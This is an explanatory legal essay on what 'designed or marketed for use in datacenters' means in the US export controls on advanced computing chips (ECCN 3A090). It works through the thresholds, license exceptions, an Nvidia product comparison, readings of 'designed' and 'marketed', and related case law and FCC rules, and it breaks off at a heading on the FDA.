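# What "designed or marketed for data centers" means in export control law

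## Where the phrase appears and what depends on it

The phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" comes from the US export rules for advanced computing chips. Together with a chip's performance figures, it determines whether a company needs government permission to send the chip, or a product that contains it, to China and many other countries. The US government introduced the phrase in October 2023 without defining it. The data-center test is whether a particular chip fits the phrase. For the most powerful chips, the test determines whether a strict licensing route or an easier one applies. For a class of smaller, very efficient chips, it determines whether the rule applies at all.

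### Export licenses and control numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on chips. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export license is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The EAR also cover reexports, in which goods move from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

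Most goods need no license for most destinations. An exporter checks whether a product needs one by first looking for it on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods, software and technology under five-character codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). In the code 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The exporter then checks the code against the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:1 contains countries of national security concern, D:4 countries of missile proliferation concern, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain closer US partners.

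When the code and the destination together require a license, the exporter may still be able to rely on a license exception, which is a standing permission for transactions that meet published conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. That policy may be a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, in which BIS looks at the facts of the transaction without presuming denial.

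### How 3A090 measures a chip

3A090 is the ECCN for advanced computing chips. It covers chips based on two numbers, regardless of type, so graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic and custom chips can all fall under it. The definitions and thresholds below come from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, as of 12 August 2026.

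Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation computes D = A × B + C, the basic step of matrix arithmetic and so of neural networks. The bit length is the length of the largest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "TOPS" or "TFLOPS" figure on a data sheet. Counted this way, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

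If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest TPP. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values. The exporter must also use the figure for dense matrices, although data sheets often feature a higher one for sparse matrices, where the chip saves work by skipping zeros. The peak rate is assumed to be the highest one the manufacturer claims in its own literature, so even the numerical part of 3A090 depends partly on how the company describes its chip.

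Performance density relates this power to the size of the chip:

$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures found in practically every leading-edge processor.

The thresholds are these:

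- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more (paragraph a.1), or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more (a.2).
- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92 (b.1), or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92 (b.2).

A further paragraph, 3A090.c, deals with high-bandwidth memory, and the data-center test plays no part in it.

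The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added the density measure to stop buyers from assembling a larger number of smaller data-center chips with the same combined power. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of exactly 5.92 has about 811 square millimeters of silicon, close to the largest die that a factory can normally print in one piece. If it were divided into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600, an area of about 270 square millimeters and the same density, so each would still meet a.2 despite being well below 4,800. BIS reserved paragraph .a for the most powerful data-center chips and meant paragraph .b for weaker ones that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems.

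### Note 2 and its purpose

A small, efficient chip in a gaming computer can have the same density as one in a server, so the density measure can cover both. BIS dealt with this in Note 2 to 3A090, which excludes a chip from paragraphs .a and .b only if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800. On the ordinary reading of "not designed or marketed," the chip must be neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so a chip designed for something else but marketed for data centers is still covered.

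BIS said it wanted Note 2 to ensure that in future the thresholds would "not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits). The thresholds are fixed while chips keep improving, so without the note, 3A090 would cover more of these chips with each generation. Newer manufacturing processes fit more transistors into each square millimeter, and chip makers now put matrix-arithmetic units into graphics chips for games and design work as well as into server chips. A midsize graphics chip can therefore pass the density threshold of 5.92 even if its buyers and their uses for it haven't changed.

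Note 2 protects a gaming or workstation chip however high its performance density, but only while its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, 3A090.a applies. BIS created a license exception for such chips in the same rule, under a heading that describes them as "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities."

BIS also asked the public to help with the wording. In section D, question 5, it requested comments on how to refine 3A090 so that it would cover only chips of concern for training large AI systems, and how "to more specifically define" chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Comments were due by 18 December 2023. (The passage that introduces Note 2 directs readers to question 6, which concerns the definition of a company's headquarters; this looks like a numbering slip.)

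In August 2026, entry 3A090 still did not define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." The Commerce Control List puts single quotation marks around terms that an entry defines for itself, such as 'total processing performance' (TPP), but this phrase has none. The entry's line for related definitions reads "N/A." The technical notes explain how to calculate TPP, the other condition in Note 2, including how to treat sparse matrices. They contain nothing on the data-center test, so exporters have to argue about whether an item meets it.

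### The same words in other provisions

The phrase also helps determine which items qualify for two license exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, § 740.8 of the EAR, makes both exceptions available for everything in 3A090 except items "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" that meet the parameters of 3A090.a. NAC covers exports and reexports to Macau, to D:5 countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of those places, and the exporter must notify BIS first. ACA covers D:1 and D:4 countries, as well as transfers within a country, and requires no notice.

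The 3A090 entry expresses the same division differently. It makes NAC and ACA available for .a chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more if they are not for data centers, and for .b chips if they are. The condition on .b chips, which appears to give data-center products easier treatment, is always met. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under a.1, and Note 2 excludes chips below that threshold that are not for data centers, so paragraph .b covers only data-center chips.

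A finding under Note 2 also affects how finished products are classified. Graphics cards and servers have their own ECCNs, chiefly 4A090 and a set of paragraphs ending in ".z," which apply to products that contain a 3A090 chip. Under Note 4, a chip that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 does not bring the card or server containing it into those entries. The chip may still be subject to other entries on the control list and to the separate rules on prohibited end uses and end users. For products that remain in 3A090, the exporter must put the ECCN on the commercial invoice and state whether the chip falls under .a or .b.

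Later rules have kept the phrase and extended its use. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in April 2024, split a single license exception into two, NAC and ACA. It also added the phrase to the license review policies of two end-use provisions, § 744.23 and § 744.6. Under those policies, applications for 3A090 chips get case-by-case review unless the chip is designed or marketed for data centers and meets 3A090.a. BIS described the chips that get case-by-case review as "less sensitive."

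In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded the controls on 3A090.a chips in the AI Diffusion Rule to require a license for every destination. A presumption introduced the same month, now in Note 1 to 3A090.a, requires chip factories and packaging companies to treat many advanced chips as data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The note's wording is slightly different ("designed or marketed for datacenters," without "use in"), but nothing in the entry suggests that BIS meant a different test. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, changed how the agency reviews license applications for China and Macau but did not change the text of 3A090.

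BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in July 2026 BIS was applying the worldwide requirement for .a chips only to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The United Arab Emirates moved into group A:5 that month, but BIS kept the chip requirements there for everyone except the government and approved companies.

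The most recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a return to the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with new requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Transactions with qualifying US-headquartered customers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The summary of the November rule mentions no change to Note 2 or to the performance thresholds. The rule does amend the control list, including the presumption for chip factories, so companies must now use the amended entry to classify chips. With more countries on the list, the data-center test also affects more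 shipments.

### What the answer changes

The table below shows the results for an export from the United States to China. It uses the August 2026 thresholds and the review policy in the eCFR's *Regional stability*, § 742.6 of the EAR, as of June 2026.

| TPP and performance density | For data centers? | Result under 3A090 | NAC or ACA | Review of a license application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP 4,800 or more, any density | Yes | .a, needs a license | Not available | Presumption of denial; case by case if the chip and the exporter meet the January 2026 conditions |
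| TPP 4,800 or more, any density | No | .a, needs a license or an exception | NAC available | Same policy under § 742.6; case by case under § 744.23 |
| TPP 1,600 to below 4,800, density 5.92 or more | Yes | .a, needs a license | Not available | Presumption of denial; case by case if the chip and the exporter meet the January 2026 conditions |
| TPP 1,600 to below 4,800, density 5.92 or more | No | No control | No need | None |
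| TPP 2,400 to below 4,800 with density 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP 1,600 to below 2,400 with density 3.2 to below 5.92 | Yes | .b, needs a license or an exception | NAC available | Same policy under § 742.6; case by case under § 744.23 |
| TPP 2,400 to below 4,800 with density 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP 1,600 to below 2,400 with density 3.2 to below 5.92 | No | No control | No need | None |
| Below all of these thresholds | Either | No control | No need | None |

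A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in 3A090.a whatever its purpose, so the data-center test determines only whether the exporter may use NAC. For 3A090.b chips, the test determines whether the chip is controlled but eligible for NAC, or not controlled. The test makes the most difference for chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 4,800 and a density of 5.92 or more. The exporter needs a license for such a chip and cannot use NAC or ACA if it is for data centers, but 3A090 imposes nothing if it is not. There is no intermediate category for doubtful cases.

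The January 2026 policy has narrowed that gap a little for exports to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit, and any chip in the high-density band is far below the TPP limit. The applicant must still meet heavy conditions, none of which apply under 3A090 to the maker of an uncontrolled chip. The applicant must show that there is enough supply for US customers, keep total shipments of the product to China and Macau to no more than half of the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and have an independent US laboratory test the chips before export.

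The more lenient review under § 744.23 may matter less than the April 2024 text suggests. That section covers, among other things, shipments to companies outside China that are headquartered in China. By June 2026, § 742.6 contained a presumption of denial for the same companies regardless of data-center use, and its policy took precedence when an application met the criteria of more than one review policy. The data-center test therefore probably matters less when a license application is reviewed than at the earlier stages, where it determines whether an exporter must apply.

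### An example: the L4 and the RTX 4500 Ada

Two Nvidia products show how large the difference can be. The L4 is a server card, and the RTX 4500 Ada is a graphics card for workstations (professional desktop computers). Both use the same die design, with an area of about 294 square millimeters, but the L4 uses much less power and is slower.

The L4 performs about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense matrices. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 1,940, and dividing that by the die area gives a density of about 6.6. The RTX 4500 Ada performs about 317 trillion such operations, for a TPP of about 2,540 and a density of about 8.6. Both chips have a TPP above 1,600 but well below 4,800, and a density above 5.92. Based on these figures alone, both meet paragraph a.2, and the workstation card exceeds the thresholds by more.

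The data-center test then separates them. The L4 is a server product, so Note 2 does not apply to it. It needs a license for China, and NAC is not available. If the RTX 4500 Ada is neither designed nor marketed for data centers, Note 2 takes its chip out of 3A090 and Note 4 keeps the card out of 4A090. Those entries would then not require a license to export the card to China, even though it is about 30 percent faster than the L4. If BIS concluded that Nvidia did design or market the workstation card for data centers, the card would be treated like the L4, even though its chip had not changed.

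Nvidia could also try to leave 3A090 by making the chips slower. On this die, a density below 5.92 means a TPP below about 1,740, which would only move a data-center chip from paragraph .a to paragraph .b. To escape both paragraphs, the TPP has to fall below 1,600, a cut of about 18 percent for the L4 and about 37 percent for the RTX 4500 Ada. The RTX 4500 Ada avoids that cut if it is not considered designed or marketed for data centers.

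## What "designed for" a data center can mean

Nvidia built the L4 and the RTX 4500 Ada on the same die design, so a test that treats them differently needs a meaning of "designed" that distinguishes them. The regulations don't directly provide one. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, had no entry for "designed" on its own or for "designed or marketed." It does define several longer terms that contain the word, and exporters can argue from those definitions.

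### Intent, features and capability

"Designed for use in datacenters" could refer to what a chip's developers wanted, to what they made, or to what the chip can do.

On the intent reading, a chip is designed for data centers if its developers intended it to be used in them. The evidence for this is in plans, budgets and internal messages. Two identical chips could be classified differently if their makers had different aims.

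On the features reading, a chip is designed for data centers if its developers gave it properties that suit it to data-center work in particular. An outsider could often judge this from the chip and its technical documents, without seeing the company's files.

On the capability reading, a chip is designed for a data center if it would work in one, even if its makers did not intend that use and none of its properties serve it.

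The EAR's definitions for missile controls distinguish equipment designed for a use from equipment that is merely suitable for it. Equipment is "designed or modified" if its development or modification gave it specified properties that make it fit for a particular application. It can still have other uses. For example, a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile may also handle corrosive fluids other than propellants. Equipment is "usable in" or "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured, modified or specified it for that purpose. The glossary's example is a military-specification memory circuit, which would be "capable of" operation in a guidance system. These definitions apply only to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to limit missile exports, so they do not govern 3A090. But they show that BIS already had terms for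 mere suitability and did not use them in Note 2.

Suppose a company develops one general-purpose graphics die, plans from the start to sell it in gaming, workstation and server cards, and includes matrix-arithmetic units because customers in all three markets want them.

Under the intent reading, data centers were one of several purposes for the die. Note 2 doesn't contain the words "solely," "primarily" or "specially," so it is unclear whether one purpose among several is enough. If any data-center purpose counts, the company designed the die for data centers. If only the main purpose counts, somebody has to decide how to measure it, because the company might have expected more revenue from servers but more unit sales from games.

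Under the features reading, the matrix units do not show whether the die was designed for data centers, because games use them too. BIS would have to find properties that make sense mainly in a server. If the die has none, the company did not design it for data centers, even if it always expected to sell some there, and only its marketing could make the chip subject to export controls. Under the capability reading, the die is a data-center chip if it can run in a server.

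Another definition in the glossary, Part 772, describes an encryption component as something "designed or intended for use in" another encryption item. This wording suggests that "designed" and "intended" mean different things, since "intended" would otherwise add little. The evidence is modest, though, because the definition belongs to a different set of controls and drafters often use overlapping words.

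### Why capability would leave Note 2 almost empty

Note 2 matters only for chips that would otherwise meet 3A090.a or .b, all of which have a TPP of at least 1,600, or 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A graphics chip that fast can do useful work in a server if someone connects it to power, cooling and a host processor. Operators can install ordinary desktop graphics cards in server racks without changing the chip.

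If a chip counted as "designed for use in datacenters" just because it could be used in one, Note 2 would exclude hardly anything. It could still exclude a chip whose permanent firmware lets it start only inside one model of car. But ordinary gaming and workstation chips would all stay in 3A090, which is what BIS wrote the note to prevent.

The same reading would also defeat much of the license exception for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Faster chips are even more likely to be useful in a server, so hardly any would qualify. But BIS meant the exception for consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities, so it plainly expected some chips with those capabilities to fall outside the data-center class. Courts usually avoid an interpretation that leaves a provision with almost no effect, and this reading would do that to two provisions.

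A chip's capabilities can still be evidence of what it was designed for. A chip that cannot run for long periods under load, or that does not fit in any server, was probably not designed for servers. The fact that a chip can run in a server is only weak evidence that it was designed for one.

### Either design or marketing is enough

Let D stand for "designed for data centers" and M for "marketed for data centers." The ordinary reading of the exclusion in Note 2 is then:

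$$\text{not }(D \text{ or } M) = (\text{not } D) \text{ and } (\text{not } M)$$

"Not designed or marketed for data centers" would usually mean neither designed nor marketed for them, just as a shop that does "not sell beer or wine" sells neither. An exporter could argue for a looser reading, in which a chip escapes the control if it is either not designed or not marketed for data centers. For a chip with a TPP of 2,500 and a density of 8, the two readings compare as follows.

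| Designed for data centers? | Marketed for data centers? | Ordinary reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In 3A090 | In 3A090 |
| Yes | No | In 3A090 | Outside |
| No | Yes | In 3A090 | Outside |
| No | No | Outside | Outside |

The rest of the regulations support the ordinary reading. In § 740.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the same phrase without the "not" to exclude items from NAC, and there it clearly covers an item that meets either condition. Note 2 refers exporters to NAC and ACA for items that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP of 4,800 or more. Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 5,000 for games but markets it for data centers. On the looser reading, Note 2 would refer the exporter to an exception that § 740.8 withholds from that chip, a conflict the ordinary reading avoids.

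Drafters who want to require both design and marketing can join the two conditions with "and." The Energy Department's definition of an appliance lamp, in the eCFR, covers a lamp of up to 40 watts only if it is specifically designed to operate in a household appliance and is designated and marketed for that use when sold at retail. An oven lamp that its maker sells as an ordinary bulb does not meet this definition, but it would if the conditions were joined by "or," as they are in Note 2.

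Two mixed cases show what this means for chips. In the first, a company designs a chip for games, sells it for a year, and then starts to advertise it for servers. The design has not changed, but the company now markets the chip for data centers, so Note 2 no longer excludes it. Note 2 does not specify when the change takes effect. Exporters must classify an item when they ship it, so the sensible reading is that the new advertising affects only later shipments.

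In the other case, a company designs a chip for servers, the server business fails, and the company sells the stock only to gamers. It has never advertised the chip for data centers. The chip's design alone keeps it in 3A090, but the three readings differ on for how long. On the intent reading, the chip stays in permanently because later sales don't change its original purpose. On the capability reading, it stays in for as long as it works in a server. On the features reading, the company may be able to take it out of 3A090 by changing the product.

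Part 772 gives some support for that last possibility. Under a note to its definition of "technology", modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. The company can therefore argue that the chip has a new design if it permanently disables the functions that served data centers and adapts the chip to gaming cards. Changing only the packaging and price creates no new design. This distinction fits the purpose of the control, because a buyer could put an unmodified server chip back into a server.

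### The die, the packaged chip or the card

So far "the chip" has referred to several objects. A die is the bare silicon. A packaged chip is one or more dies in a housing with electrical connections, and by this stage the maker has fixed which processing units work and how fast they run. A graphics card adds memory, power circuits, connectors and usually a cooler. Part 772 would call the card an "electronic assembly," meaning a set of electronic components connected to perform a function and replaceable as a unit.

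The heading of 3A090 is "Integrated circuits," which suggests that the data-center condition applies to the chip. Note 2, as it appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), uses the broader word "items," which could include a card. But the same "items" must have a TPP below 4,800, and TPP is a total over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. It would be odd for "items" to mean the chip in the performance condition and the card in the data-center condition.

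The phrase "designed for" a data center is hard to apply to a chip because many of the design choices that separate a server product from a desktop product concern the card rather than the chip. For example, the cooler is part of the card, so a company can use the same packaged chip on an office card with a fan and on a server card with a bare metal heat sink.

If the design test applies to the die, it gives the same result for every product that shares the die, so it cannot separate the L4 from the RTX 4500 Ada. If the company designed the die partly for servers, and a partial purpose is enough, every gaming card that uses the die contains a chip designed for data centers. If nothing on the die is specific to servers, even the server card contains a chip that was not designed for data centers, and only marketing for data centers can keep that chip in 3A090.

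Judging the card separates them easily, but it fits the rule's structure less well. Under Note 4, an exclusion passes upward from the chip to the card and the computer, so the exporter is supposed to classify the chip first and use the result to classify the card. If the card's cooler determined the chip's purpose, and the chip's status determined the card's classification, the reasoning would be circular. Some chips are also exported without a card, for example when a chip maker supplies companies that build cards.

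Under the February 2025 text of Note 1 to 3A090.a, factories and packaging companies must presume that a qualifying chip is "3A090.a and designed or marketed for datacenters." The attestations that can overcome this presumption concern TPP, performance density, transistor counts and high-bandwidth memory, not coolers or cards. BIS was therefore willing to apply the phrase to a chip before it was mounted on anything, although a presumption for factories is little help in judging a finished product on the facts.

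The license exception in section 740.8 applies to "any item" classified under 3A090, 4A090 or the related ".z" paragraphs, so the item can be a card or a complete computer with its own classification. A card maker can therefore rely on the card's cooling and connectors as part of the item's design.

For Note 2, the most workable object is probably the packaged chip as its maker configures it for a particular product line. The packaged chip is still an integrated circuit, as the heading requires, but looking at its configuration also captures differences between chips that share a die. The definition of "development" in Part 772 supports this reading because it covers "configuration design" and "integration design" along with layouts and prototypes. Choosing which units to enable, how much power to allow and what kind of card the chip will go into can therefore all count as design. The card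 is then evidence of what the maker configured the chip for.

This does not help when a company puts the same packaged chip, with the same settings, on a server card and a desktop card. A strict chip-level reading would treat both cards the same way. BIS could avoid that by treating each card and its chip as one product, but the entry contains no such rule.

### The "intended design goal"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to explaining "designed" in the preamble to its April 2024 rule, where it described what exporters must submit when they notify BIS under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). They must supply the item's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and a document, such as a data sheet, that shows "the intended design goal" and how the company markets the item. BIS uses this material to decide whether the item is eligible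 for the exception.

"Intended" and "goal" both describe a purpose in somebody's mind, so the passage supports the intent reading. The singular "goal" may also suggest that BIS was thinking of one main purpose for each product, although a single noun is weak evidence for this. That interpretation would help a company whose gaming chip has some secondary use in servers.

The regulation is more neutral. Under § 740.8(c)(1), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires documentation of "how the item is designed and marketed," and singles out data-center use. An exporter could answer "how the item is designed" by listing features, without describing anyone's intentions. *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, the BIS filing guidance, repeats most of this wording but presents the choice as "datacenter or consumer use." It also recommends limiting each notification to one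 model number, which suggests that BIS expects to judge a named product rather than a die that several products share.

A preamble can help interpret a regulation, but it can't replace the text. The proof BIS accepts also weakens the case for defining "designed for" by intent alone. A data sheet lists a product's speeds, memory, power and connections for customers. It shows the company's intent only as far as the company has built it into the product or announced it to buyers. BIS does not require engineers' emails or the minutes of planning meetings, which would be better evidence of private intent.

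The April 2024 passage does not address Note 2, though the phrase should presumably mean the same there as it does for NAC notifications. An exporter files a NAC notification for an item that is still in 3A090 or a related entry. The owner of a chip that Note 2 excludes has no reason to file one, so BIS may never see the documents the exclusion depends on.

### The "specially designed" definition

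Many entries on the control list use the term "specially designed," which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has defined at length. According to the BIS *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), the current definition took effect in October 2013, and exporters need it only where an entry uses the term. Note 2 uses "designed" without "specially," so the definition does not apply, but it is still the EAR's most detailed account of how to prove what something was designed for.

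The definition has a catch and a release. Paragraph (a) catches an item in either of two ways. Under (a)(1), the item has properties, resulting from its development, that are "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance, characteristics or functions in the relevant entry. Under (a)(2), it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use with a product that the US control lists describe. Paragraph (a)(2) is very broad, so paragraph (b) releases such parts and components on any one of six grounds:

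- The government has formally classified the part in an entry that does not use "specially designed," or as EAR99, the residual class for items that no entry lists.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It matches a part of a lightly controlled or uncontrolled product that is or was in production. The function and performance must be the same, and the form may differ only to make the part fit.
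- Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled products and lightly controlled or uncontrolled ones.
- Its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- Its developers knew that it would go into EAR99 products, either alone or together with products under control only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The glossary explains "peculiarly responsible" using the example of a garage door opener. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal to another device, so someone could use it to trigger a charge. But it is not specially designed for that, because it has a short range and simpler encoding than a detonating device normally needs. A device with long range, interference-resistant encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test.

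This reasoning applies well to chips. A gaming chip that could run in a server is like the garage door opener, because it shares a function with the controlled product but may lack the properties peculiar to data-center use. Capability alone therefore does not meet the test. The test also does not depend on private intent, because the developers must have built their purpose into the product. TPP and performance density could not be the peculiar properties, because gaming chips reach the same figures. BIS would have to identify properties peculiar to data-center use, and Note 2 does not list any.

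The releases would work badly if applied to 3A090. A company that planned one chip for both servers and ordinary gaming computers could claim the release for parts developed for both kinds of product. A server chip could also be released once an equivalent chip was in production and used in uncontrolled gaming products. BIS guidance on this second release tells exporters that the original design intent doesn't matter. That is sensible for screws and fuel pumps, because a part in common civilian use usually deserves little control, but under 3A090 it would let a company remove a server chip from control by launching a gaming product that contains the same chip.

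When "specially designed" appears in a note that removes items from control, BIS has exporters apply only paragraph (a) of the definition, without the releases. But those notes generally free items specially designed for a harmless use, whereas Note 2 frees items not designed for the sensitive use, so the guidance does not settle the matter by analogy. If BIS wanted to borrow from the definition, (a)(1) alone would work better than the whole. For end items, meaning finished products ready for use, (a)(1) is already the entire test, with no separate releases.

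An exporter who claims a release based on what the developers knew must have documents "contemporaneous" with development that, in their totality, prove the point. The glossary lists concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts as examples. Without such documents, the exporter cannot use these releases. The product's first use and main market are irrelevant to these releases, which depend on what the developers knew at the time.

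Applied to chips, this approach would stop a company from inventing a gaming purpose after BIS questioned a sale. It would also make early marketing plans evidence of design, so "designed" and "marketed" would partly depend on the same documents. The approach has two weaknesses. First, chip companies have known since October 2023 that data-center purpose affects classification, and they can write their planning documents accordingly. Second, a distributor who buys cards for resale normally has no access to the designer's files. BIS tells exporters who don't know the development history that they can't use the releases that depend on it. If Note 2 worked the same way, a distributor would need the chip maker's help to classify a gaming card, whereas a features test would let the distributor start with the card itself.

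### *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*

The closest judicial treatment of the phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). In 1978 the Illinois village of Hoffman Estates required a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." A license cost $150, sellers had to record each buyer's name and address, and violations brought fines of $10 to $500 a day. Flipside, a store that sold records, jewelry and smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance, arguing among other things that the wording was unconstitutionally vague. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed without a dissent.

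The appeals court had wondered whether "designed" required an item to be suited only to drug use, and whether the intent of the retailer or the manufacturer mattered. The Supreme Court began with a dictionary meaning of "design," to fashion according to a plan, and concluded that the phrase covered at least an item "principally used with illegal drugs by virtue of its objective features," meaning features designed by the manufacturer. The intentions of the retailer and the customer did not matter. The phrase covered a roach clip, which holds the end of a marijuana cigarette, and the village police chief testified that he had never seen anyone use one for another purpose. It did not cover ordinary pipes, because their main use was with tobacco.

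Flipside had itself conceded that the phrase referred to physical characteristics. It added in its brief that any relevant intent was the designer's, which was "absorbed into the physical attributes" of the finished product. This reconciles the intent and features readings, because the designer's purpose still matters but an outsider looks for it in the product.

The Court found "marketed for use" easier to interpret. The phrase described a retailer's intentional display and marketing of goods, because a retailer "could scarcely 'market' items 'for' a particular use without intending that use." Flipside had placed drug magazines and books near its pipes and colored rolling papers. The Court treated design and marketing as alternative standards, either of which could trigger the license requirement, which is also how Note 2 is ordinarily read.

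The Court's account of "designed" would favor the features reading for chips. A gaming chip used mainly for games would resemble the ordinary pipe, even if some buyers put it in servers, while a chip whose features lead customers to use it mainly in servers would resemble the roach clip. The chip maker's private plans would matter little unless they affected the product's features, and a distributor's plans would not affect whether the chip was "designed for" a data center.

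The comparison is weaker for a chip that people use heavily in both places. The Court used the words "at least" to describe a clear core of cases and did not draw the outer boundary, so it never decided whether an item with two substantial uses is "designed for" each of them. "Principally used" also depends on customers, and a new chip has none yet. A card that gamers buy in its first year may go mostly to AI companies in its third. The Court required the use to follow from the card's features, which would not change, but the mix of buyers could still change how people describe the design.

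*Hoffman Estates* decided the constitutional question of whether the ordinance gave fair warning. It does not bind BIS or a court to a particular meaning of similar words in the EAR. A court reading Note 2 would look first at the regulation's text, structure and purpose, and could treat the ruling as a persuasive example of how businesses understand the phrase.

Its reasoning on vagueness applies more directly to the data-center test. Because the ordinance did not reach constitutionally protected conduct, Flipside could have it struck down on its face only by showing that it was vague in every application. A chip maker making the same challenge to the data-center test would face a similar obstacle, because some products, such as accelerators sold only in server racks, plainly meet the test. The Court also applies a looser standard to economic regulation, since businesses can be expected to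 study the rules and can often ask the authorities what they mean. Willful export violations are crimes, and criminal laws need to be clearer, but the Court upheld the ordinance even under the test for a "quasi-criminal" law.

A company punished over a chip that was hard to classify would have a better argument, because the Court left room for challenges to how the ordinance was applied in particular cases. The Court noted that village officials had been confused about which items the ordinance covered, and said further administrative rules could narrow the ambiguities. Hoffman Estates had guidelines that named papers, pipes and clips, but entry 3A090 had no comparable guidance in August 2026.

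The U.S. Supreme Court also thought it significant that the village relied mainly on marketing, which avoided the "more ambiguous item-by-item analysis" of design and carried a lower risk of discriminatory enforcement. Similarly, if a company advertises a chip for servers, Note 2 cannot exclude it, so BIS does not have to decide which reading of "designed" is right.

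## What "marketed for" a data center can mean

A company can start or stop advertising a chip for servers without changing the chip. In Note 2, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not specify whose marketing counts, which statements qualify, the date for judging them, or how much marketing is enough. These gaps matter most for chips below the TPP limit of 4,800. If a gaming chip with a TPP of 2,500 and a performance density of 8 was not designed for data centers, its marketing alone determines whether exporting it to China requires a license under 3A090.

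Two other US agencies have long classified goods partly by how companies sell them, and their rules suggest some answers.

### The FCC's Class A and Class B

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the radio interference that electronic equipment may cause. In its rules, *§ 15.3 Definitions* (eCFR, as of July 2026) defines Class A digital devices as those marketed for commercial, industrial or business environments, and Class B devices as those marketed for homes. Class B devices must meet tighter limits, because a neighbor's radio or television may be close by. Graphics cards fall under these rules as "peripheral devices," a term that includes circuit boards that speed up a computer.

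A device that a company markets to both businesses and the general public is Class B, regardless of the size of each market. The definition of Class A excludes anything the company also markets to the general public, and Class B applies "notwithstanding" business use.

The FCC classifies personal computers as Class B. Its example of a personal computer is one that the company sells through a retail outlet or mail-order catalog, advertises to the public or hobbyists, and designs to run on a battery or a 120-volt supply. The company can ask for different treatment if it shows that the computer's price or performance makes it unsuitable for homes. The FCC can also put a type of device that repeatedly causes harmful interference into Class B "regardless of its intended use." Under these rules, marketing determines the initial classification, but facts about the product can change it. BIS has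 not included a similar provision in Note 2.

The FCC class is a poor substitute for the data-center test. An older HP storage manual explains that the rating label on a device shows its class, so an exporter can easily look it up. A Class A label on a graphics card suggests that its maker does not sell it to the public, but business environments include offices and factories as well as data centers. A Class B label is even less informative, because the FCC encourages makers of business equipment to meet the Class B limits voluntarily. A company that markets one card to both gamers and server operators has to meet those limits, so the card would be in both Class B and 3A090.

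### The FDA's "intended use"

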